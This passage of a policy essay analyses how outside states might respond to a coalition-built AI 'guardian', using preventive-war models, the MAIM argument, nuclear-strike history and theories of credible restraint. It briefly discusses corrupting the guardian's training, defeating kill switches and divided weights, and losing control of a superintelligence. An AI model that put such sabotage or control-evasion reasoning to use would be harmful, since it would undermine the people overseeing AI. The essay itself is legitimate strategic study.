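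These governments are hedging, which means keeping ties with both sides to avoid depending on either. None of the four theories is mainly about hedging. Gazeta News' *Waico e Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Brazil's government openly argues that the country cannot depend on a Chinese or a Western model. Ettore Arpini, an AI governance specialist interviewed there, worries that a decision in Washington could block a foreign AI overnight and freeze an economy that relied on it.

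Something like this had already happened on a small scale. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two strongest models for about eighteen days. AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, a blog post, says the order helped push American firms towards Chinese models, whose share of those firms' usage on one popular platform rose from about 11 per cent to over 30. But the 11 per cent figure dates from before February, so the June order cannot have caused the whole rise, and the Chinese models were also far cheaper.

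Countries that sign with Washington are still subject to its export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries, to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through foreign data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, alongside Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. American companies are exempt. A junior member of a coalition guardian might expect similar treatment, which weakens the case for joining.

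### Beijing's organisation

China proposed its own body in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Brazil, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 34.

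Xi Jinping used the launch to criticise American policy without naming it. He opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He would surely say the same of a guardian that answered to Washington and its allies. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and thirty countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system, Fortune (2026) reports. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A coalition guardian would therefore face opposition from more than the coalition's rivals.

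WAICO looks like a rival coalition but shows few signs of being a dangerous one. It deals with standards, training and cooperation, and its members have not pooled chips or promised to defend one another. It is closer to soft balancing, though Brooks and Wohlforth's objection applies, since China might want such a body simply to win customers for its models. China's commitment to openness may not last. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. If it went ahead, other governments would have to decide whether the limits were a sign of racing, like the absence of fission papers from journals in 1942, or ordinary caution about models that can hack.

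China's strongest leverage is its near-monopoly on several critical minerals, and it restricted exports of them during the tariff war of 2025. When Washington tightened its chip rules in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Even a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain might still depend on China for minerals.

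### Talking to the rival

China has also kept talking to the United States. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

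After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. If Bessent's version is right, a guardian that used force without human approval would break the understanding. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI.

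In the past year China has built an organisation, threatened supplies and opened a dialogue, and the dialogue has not replaced the organisation or the threats. This would not surprise Waltz, because rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents while each tries to get ahead. Lake's theory fits China badly, since nothing China has done suggests that it would accept American commands in return for order. Walt's theory could be tested by seeing whether Beijing eases its pressure when Washington eases its own, but the two governments have not yet given it a fair trial. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

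## Estimating whether an outsider would attack first

None of China's responses so far to American AI policy would stop a coalition from finishing a guardian. An outsider that expected to be powerless against the guardian might consider a preventive attack, and it would have to strike before the guardian could defend itself.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to grow much stronger may sincerely offer its neighbour a generous deal, but once it is stronger it can demand more. The neighbour knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Both would prefer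 the deal if someone could enforce it.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the speed of a shift in power affects whether it leads to war. Suppose a coalition and an outsider share a resource worth 10 units a year. If the outsider fought now, it could expect to gain 60 units in total. Once the coalition has its guardian, fighting would bring only 10, so the outsider could bargain for no more than that. Even if the coalition gave up the whole resource this year, the outsider would get only 20 in total, so it would do better to fight now. If the outsider's expected gain from fighting fell by only 5 units a year, the coalition could make up the loss by giving it half the resource each year. A guardian that gained its powers over a decade would therefore be less provocative than one that gained them in a month, even if both ended up equally strong.

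### When an attack pays

Suppose the outsider is choosing between attacking and doing nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the coalition will subjugate it if the project goes ahead, and *L* the loss it would then suffer. Doing nothing costs *q* × *L* on average. An attack costs *c*, the price of the war, and has a chance *s* of stopping the project for good. If the attack fails, the outsider still faces the original danger, so attacking costs *c* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *L* on average. That is less than the cost of doing nothing when

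*s* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If subjugation is five times as bad as the war, *L* is 100 when *c* is 20. With an even chance of stopping the project, attacking is the better choice when *q* is above 0.4. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the rule shows what a coalition would have to change to make itself safer. The outsider will act on its own beliefs about them, even if those beliefs are wrong. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the US government. Its editors draw from his argument that a disarming strike might be technically infeasible, but the fear of one could still motivate an attack.

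The rule leaves out revenge. A coalition that survived an attack would probably treat the attacker more harshly than it had planned to. Suppose a failed attack raises the chance of subjugation to 0.8. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss from attacking is 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60, so attacking is the better choice only if *q* was already above 0.6.

It also treats every attack as a war, when an outsider could try sabotage instead. Suppose that corrupting the guardian's training has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project, but the outsider expects to lose just 2 by trying it, because the coalition may never learn who did it. Under the original rule, sabotage is then worth trying when *q* is above 0.1, and open war becomes the better choice only when *q* is above 0.6. A coalition should therefore expect sabotage from governments that would never consider bombing it.

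### Spreading the computers among allies

A coalition can put its data centres in several countries, which affects both *s* and *c*. Suppose an outsider has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any one site, each attack succeeds independently, and the guardian survives if at least one site does. The table shows how high *q* must be before an attack is worthwhile, with *L* still at 100. The last column assumes that hitting several allies brings more armies into the war and doubles *c*.

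| Sites | Chance of destroying all of them (*s*) | Attack pays if *q* is above (*c* = 20) | Attack pays if *q* is above (*c* = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.19 | Never | Never |

Adding a second site barely helps, but sixteen sites would deter even an outsider that was certain it would otherwise be subjugated. This assumes that the guardian can keep working with only one surviving site. If a guardian with four sites needed all of them, the outsider would have to destroy only one, and its chance of success would rise from 66 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

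Some protections against a rogue host, including the divided weights and kill switches in Forethought's plan, could also help an outsider disable the guardian. If the guardian needed every founder's piece of the weights to run, an outsider could stop it by destroying one piece. An outsider could also frighten the most nervous government into using its kill switch. A scheme in which any six of nine pieces unlock the weights would be harder to break.

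Attacks on different sites may not be independent, since one piece of malicious code could reach all sixteen if they ran the same software. Allied sites may also be easier to hit than the host state's. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which are much closer to it than any in America. Spreading the guardian across allied sites is most useful when the allies are well defended, the sites run different software, and each has enough computers and weights to keep the guardian working.

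Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into protecting, threatening and reassuring, which correspond roughly to lowering *s*, raising *c* and lowering *q*. He stresses that threats work poorly against sabotage, because a government cannot retaliate if it doesn't know who was responsible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI weapons, whoever gets ahead. Outsiders could do the same, and a government that expected to withstand the guardian would have less reason to attack it. The coalition might then have to tolerate some outside defences that limited what the guardian could do.

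### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known case that rivals would attack is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stalemate of mutual assured destruction.

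They reason that if the leading state keeps control of its AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. So *q* should include the chance of an accident. An outsider that believed every promise the coalition made might still put *q* at 0.4 if it thought the coalition's engineers were careless.

The attacks would escalate in steps. Rivals would first spy on the project. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt the training, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants would come next, followed by missiles, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, a rival could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

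Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a project could protect itself. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be exposed to insiders and hackers. They would prefer states to keep their data centres vulnerable, put them far from cities and open them to inspection, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The delay in *AI 2040* relies on a similar vulnerability. On this view, a coalition guardian would invite attack. They class an international consortium with an American project as a "monopoly strategy", though they aim most of their criticism at the American version.

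*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher who had already criticised MAIM with two colleagues, doubts that the threat of attack is credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to learn enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

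The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. Training a very capable model may need one enormous cluster, which is easy to see from space and hard to replace, so *s* would be fairly high during training. After training, the coalition could copy the weights to all its data centres, and an attacker would face the hundreds of targets the RAND essay describes. The MAIM argument is therefore stronger before the guardian exists than after.

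Sabotage is also difficult to use as a deterrent, because a rival has to let the coalition know that it is responsible and then risks retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which hides the saboteur. But a coalition that blames its own software will start again, so secret sabotage can delay a project without deterring it.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue for a similar conclusion from two premises held by people who want to race to build superintelligence. The first is that the first state to develop it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational and know this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might reasonably attack it. They might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small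 nuclear weapons, hoping the United States would not want to escalate.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves. A coalition building a guardian could hardly count on the first two. It would have to explain the danger in public to justify the ban, and nine governments could not easily hide a trillion-dollar project. The third exception is more plausible, since a government that thinks it can catch up has less reason to start a war. But that government would then be building the superintelligence the coalition wants to prevent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence and set up a way to verify that nobody is building it.

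Their argument assumes the decisive advantage, so it does not show that an attack is likely. It is meant to show only that those who believe in such an advantage should also fear a war over it. The same applies to the founders of a guardian, who could not tell their own citizens that the guardian could disarm any country on Earth while telling China that it had nothing to fear.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

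Fearon's theory explains why a shift in power can cause a war, but he doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states enough to cause one. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an AI could overcome a nuclear-armed rival only by destroying nearly all of the rival's weapons before they were launched or stopping nearly all of them in flight.

A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, aircraft, mobile launchers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and move its missiles to randomly chosen places, which even a superintelligence could not predict without information it has no way of getting. Missile defence would be harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably,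 and a government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country, as criminals do with drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defences.

Greater wealth and population help little against a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk of nuclear war.

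If he is right, China and Russia have little reason to attack a guardian, because their own nuclear weapons keep *q* low. But only nine states have nuclear weapons. A country without them, such as Vietnam or Brazil, could not deter the coalition in the same way and so would have more to fear, but it would also have almost no chance of destroying the guardian.

Fearon's argument is also a reason to doubt that the guardian would be useful, because one weak enough to leave China secure may be too weak to enforce a ban there without Chinese consent.

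Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that Fearon's countermeasures might work but think he dismisses superintelligence too easily. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. On this view, asking whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to be unsure of Fearon's conclusion, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike is possible. Fearon partly anticipated this reply. He says that if we allow for any ability that physics permits, we can no longer compare policies, because none would protect us.

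He also concedes that AI could do damage without making anyone invincible. If it made a first strike look a little more promising, governments would build more weapons and might adopt dangerous procedures to protect the ones they had. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. A coalition that was 90 per cent sure of disarming China would still face a one in ten chance of losing cities and would probably not try, but Chinese leaders might be reluctant to rely on that caution.

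### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Governments have made similar calculations about one another's nuclear programmes, and have sometimes attacked. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad and returned without loss. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, but Iraq, which was fighting Iran, did not retaliate. The raid had a high chance of destroying the reactor, and Israel suffered little for it. It is less clear whether the raid stopped Iraq from getting a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war.

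Israel bombed a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, after President George W. Bush had refused to order an American strike. According to his memoirs, American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. The guardian would face roughly the same problem at the dam. Israel said nothing publicly for more than a decade, so Syria could ignore the attack without humiliation, and it did not rebuild the reactor. Israel's silence kept *c* low, but an attack by or on a coalition of nine governments could hardly be kept as quiet.

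Iran shows how hard it is to measure *s* even after an attack. In June 2025, Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. The bombs badly damaged the enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Iran suspended cooperation with them. AI weights would be easier to hide than uranium because they are files.

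At other times governments considered an attack and decided against it. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about how much he advocated. Much of what he said in the late 1940s was about threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

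In the early 1960s American officials studied ways of crippling China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the idea, but he showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power very much, which in terms of the rule lowered the estimate of *q* × *L*. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The study was largely right, since China did not use its bombs to subjugate anyone. But a country facing a guardian would not find that very reassuring if it expected a much bigger change in power.

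In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The strike would probably have succeeded, but commanders estimated that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The United States and North Korea negotiated a freeze instead. It collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The expected harm from a war protected the programme even before it had produced a usable weapon.

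In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. Governments that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences. If China were considering an attack on an American-led guardian, two of these conditions would hold, because China fought the United States in Korea and the two have very different foreign policies. The condition about autocracy would not hold, unless Chinese leaders saw a dominant America as equally dangerous.

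This evidence is a poor match in one important respect, because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that could not reply with nuclear weapons, usually by a stronger attacker. The guardian's host would probably be the United States, which could reply with them. After border clashes in 1969, when China had only a few bombs, Soviet officials discussed striking its nuclear sites and asked an American official how Washington would react, but they did not go ahead.

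Weaker states sometimes attack stronger ones when they expect their position to get worse, as Japan did in December 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and was building a much larger navy. Japanese leaders knew they could not match American industry in a long war, but they hoped early victories would persuade Washington to settle. They badly underestimated *c*, and an outsider planning a limited strike on a coalition could make the same mistake.

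### Applying the rule to AI

The closest study of preventive war over AI is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash. It sets out the conditions that push governments towards preventive war and applies them to AI that can match or exceed people. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the absolute probability of war is low in each, but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one.

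That difference matters here because the guardian's purpose is to keep others from building dangerous AI. The rule gives a similar result if the coalition is deciding whether to attack. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of wrecking the hidden data centre at the dam, and the country that owns it can do little in return, so *c* is 5. With *L* at 100, the coalition gains from attacking if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 6 per cent. For an outsider considering an attack on the coalition, that threshold might be 40 per cent or more. On these numbers, the coalition would strike first far more often than outsiders would, and outsiders with projects of their own would know it.

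The RAND conclusion is a judgement about a situation that has never occurred, and it depends on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the study that explaining to officials how powerful AI might become could make a preventive attack more likely, but that keeping them uninformed hardly seems responsible. A coalition would have less choice than a researcher about whether to explain this, since it would have to justify its ban in public.

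RAND has also run exercises in which participants advise the US government on how to respond to a sudden advance in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the sessions that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who thought that AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This agrees with the theory that beliefs about *L* drive the choice. But it is only weak evidence of how governments would behave, because the participants were advising in an exercise and would not have had to live through any war that followed.

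Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. Missiles might, but it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and cite research that traces the story of a race largely to American companies and commentators.

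The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure AI capability, so two rivals could each believe they would win. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

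The disagreement is therefore partly about what governments will be able to see. Today's uncertainty protects the coalition because it keeps foreign leaders' estimates of *q* low. A visible leap in capability would remove that protection quickly, perhaps within weeks, and might leave members no time to disperse their computers or negotiate.

Most outsiders therefore seem unlikely to attack openly most of the time, and much more likely to attempt sabotage. A coalition could make both less attractive by making promises that outsiders can check and building limits into the guardian itself, which would give outsiders reasons to lower *q*.

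A war over Taiwan could change this estimate. Rendall and his co-authors warn that a race over AI would make a crisis over the island, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war. If China and the United States were already fighting, China would suffer most of the losses of war whatever it did next. The extra loss from attacking the coalition's data centres might then be 3 instead of 20. With an even chance of success, the attack would be worthwhile at a *q* of only 0.06.

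## Making promises that outsiders can believe

Outsiders have less reason to attack a guardian if they believe the coalition will leave them alone. But a coalition that meant to dominate everyone would make the same promise, so outsiders will want to know what the coalition would lose by breaking it. The closest historical evidence comes from states that had just won major wars and had to persuade weaker countries that they would not use all their power.

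### Victors who limited themselves

*After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist John Ikenberry, compares the settlements that followed major wars from 1648 to the end of the Cold War. A victor can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry calls the solution strategic restraint, in which the victor joins institutions that limit what it can do and give weaker states a say. In return, those states cooperate willingly, and the order may outlast the victor's lead in power.

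He thought states had become better at this. In 1815 the victors over Napoleon agreed to consult one another. In 1919 President Wilson designed the League of Nations, but the Senate kept the United States out. After 1945 the United States joined NATO, the International Monetary Fund and many other institutions. *Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter from a later book by Ikenberry, describes these arrangements as "pacts of mutual restraint and commitment" and notes that West Germany and Japan went from enemies to partners. He thought democracy helped, partly because other governments can watch a democracy make its decisions and can lobby it.

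When the Soviet Union collapsed, many scholars of Waltz's school expected America's alliances to weaken. Ikenberry argued in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that they had overlooked how institutions bind their members. Firms, officials and armies build their plans around an institution, so leaving it becomes harder every year.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions really limit a dominant state. Two years later the United States invaded Iraq over French and German opposition, and no alliance or treaty stopped it, which supports Schweller's doubt. After Americans elected a president hostile to many of these institutions in 2016, Ikenberry conceded that he had at first overstated their durability.

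The bigger difficulty for a guardian is that the United States after 1945 mostly reassured countries inside its institutions. The Soviet Union stayed outside, and American restraint towards West Germany did little to reassure it. American strategic restraint is therefore better evidence that a host state can reassure members than that a coalition can reassure outsiders. The United States also wanted allies against Moscow, whereas a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone's help.

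Outsiders have sometimes had only a spoken promise to rely on. In February 1990 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that NATO's jurisdiction would not move one inch to the east. Nobody wrote this into a treaty, and historians still argue about whether it covered anything beyond East Germany. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and Russian leaders have complained of a broken promise ever since.

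### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made doing so easy. They argue that such restraint would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely. Diplomats can help by repeating the same aims for years, but statements are easy to make, so a state that wants to be believed usually has to give up or risk something. Patell and Guest use an existing list of four ways to do this, which differ in when the state bears the loss and whether it can avoid the loss by keeping its word.

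| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would disgrace any leader who broke it |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later, often every year | No | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, by getting it back | A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks the promise |

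The model has two players, a strong state and an outsider. The strong state is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing from dominating others, or aggressive, and it knows which. It makes a promise, choosing how much it would lose by breaking it. The outsider hears the promise and either attacks, which hurts both sides and ends the game, or waits. If the outsider waits, the strong state acquires a decisive strategic advantage and can then keep or break its promise.

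Suppose an aggressive state values dominance at 100 and would lose 50 in a war and 30 by breaking the promise. If it keeps the promise it gains nothing, and if it makes no promise the outsider attacks. If it promises, waits and then breaks its word, it gains 70. An aggressive state will therefore promise as readily as a restrained one, so the promise alone does not show the outsider which kind of state it faces. An aggressive state will keep the promise only if it would lose at least 100 by breaking it. The outsider still could not tell the two kinds apart, but it would not need to, because both would keep the promise.

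If a state fears being overtaken, it must stand to lose more by breaking its promise for the promise to be credible. If an aggressive state expects to lose 40 by holding back, because a rival would catch up, it must stand to lose at least 140 by breaking the promise. The promise reveals which states are aggressive only in an unusual case. If an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, and would lose at least 150 by breaking the promise, it will refuse to promise, and its refusal will show that it is aggressive.

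### Why sunk costs fail

Sunk costs help make threats credible. A government that mobilises its army over a disputed border spends money that a less determined government would keep, so its rival learns something about its resolve. This works because the determined government has more to gain from the dispute.

A dishonest state gains more than an honest one from having its promise of restraint believed. In the example, a restrained state would pay up to 50 to avoid a war that costs 50. An aggressive state would pay up to 150, because peace would also give it the chance to win 100. The aggressive state will therefore pay any amount the restrained state would, and once the money is spent, it gives neither state a reason to keep its promise. Instalment costs have the same flaw. A coalition that spent $50 billion on hospitals in poor countries would do a lot of good, but it would not have shown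 that it was harmless.

Tying hands and reducible costs can both work in the model if the cost reaches 100. A deposit has the advantage that the state can lose it even if nobody is outraged. But a restrained state that paid a deposit and was attacked anyway would lose both the deposit and the war.

### Why the price is hard to reach

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty must still seem large to a government after it has become far more powerful. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of America's annual output, but if AI made the economy ten times larger it would be 0.3 per cent. Disgrace may matter less too. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters gained from it, and other governments can punish a state only while it needs something from them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would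 remain, since ruling as a hated tyrant is worse than leading by example, but probably too little to make a promise credible by itself.

Ukraine's experience shows that a signed promise can fail when the penalty for breaking it is too small. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. It lost its place in the G8 and came under sanctions, but its government evidently thought the territory was worth those penalties.

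The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Leaders lose elections, and those who remain may come to want more power as it comes within reach. In the model, the outsider waits only if the chance of such a change is no more than its own cost of war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the cost is 20 and the loss is 100, the limit is 20 per cent, which matches the rule for preventive attack when the attack is sure to succeed. Suppose each election has a one in ten chance of installing an aggressive government. The chance that at least one has done so is 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three, so a promise that satisfied the outsider at first would no longer do so by the third election.

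This result depends on the assumption that a government that turns aggressive will always break the promise. That is true if the penalty for breaking it is only 30. But if the penalty is already 100, a new leader who values dominance at 100 gains nothing by breaking the promise, so the change of leader does harm only if the new one values dominance at more than 100. A high enough penalty would therefore solve much of the type shift problem, which a promise that relies on the good character of those who made it would not do.

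Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where outsiders are unsure how much danger they face. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the coalition will get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the coalition would then abuse it. It then sees a 24 per cent chance of being dominated, above the 20 per cent limit. If an imperfect promise lowers the chance of abuse to 60 per cent, the total falls to 18 per cent, so a promise can prevent an attack without being fully believable.

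They also point out that a promise may need to last only until the outsider catches up. But a guardian exists partly to stop others from building the same kind of AI, so outsiders would have to trust its coalition's promise for as long as the ban lasts.

### Making the government answer to more people

Without resorting to extreme penalties, a state can make its promises harder to break quietly. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, that the United States give Congress a firmer role before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president who ignored Congress would then face greater political consequences. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, whereas an AI might carry out a first strike without soldiers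 and finish it within an hour.

Covert action is a larger gap. In extraordinary circumstances, a president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. If he tells nobody beforehand, the law requires him to report "in a timely fashion", which Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Corrupting a training run at the dam would be covert action. A coalition that wanted outsiders to believe in its restraint would have to say who must be told about the guardian's sabotage, and by when.

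Governments could also appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, though Patell and Guest think this is weak by itself. They also warn that new rules about AI weapons might persuade rivals that such weapons are on the way.

### When a coalition makes the promise

Patell and Guest write about the United States and leave promises by several states to future research. The reasoning below is based on their model and is untested.

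A promise could be easier to keep if members divided the gains from dominance. Suppose the founders in Forethought's plan shared the gains in proportion to their stakes, so that out of 100 the United States received 52 and the other eight about 2 each. If breaking the promise carried a penalty of 30 for every member, the United States would still gain 22, but each of the others would lose about 28. If six of the nine founders had to agree to break the promise, it would hold, even though a penalty of 30 would fall far short of restraining a state that could act alone and take all 100.

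This depends on two assumptions. The other members must be able to stop the United States, because otherwise the promise is worth only as much as an American one. Their gains must also be small, but Japan and South Korea might value a disarmed China at far more than 2, since China is their neighbour.

That second problem also limits how much the involvement of several leaders can reassure outsiders. Leaders of different countries may seldom want to become dictators at the same time, but they could easily agree that a rival is dangerous. A coalition is therefore better at restraining one ambitious member than at protecting a rival that all its members consider a threat.

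The penalty for breaking a promise may also shrink when several governments break it together. Each can blame the others, and the allies that would have punished a single offender have broken the promise too. It would help if every member made the promise separately to each outsider, as well as through the coalition. No government could then claim that the promise bound only the coalition, and a member that left would still be bound by it.

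Secret preparations would be riskier for a coalition, since any of nine governments could leak them. But the coalition would also have more elections, so there would be more chances for a new government to disown what its predecessor signed. Such a government matters little if the others can outvote it, unless it runs the host state, in which case it may matter more than all the others together.

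### Sharing the benefits

A coalition can also make peace more attractive. Under Forethought's plan, outsiders that kept to the limit on training would get shares in the project, cheap but restricted access to its AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a pledge that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan would reserve 10 per cent of the project for these countries, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country outside the nine founders qualified, India and China would own about 1 per cent of the project each, and Chile about 0.04 per cent.

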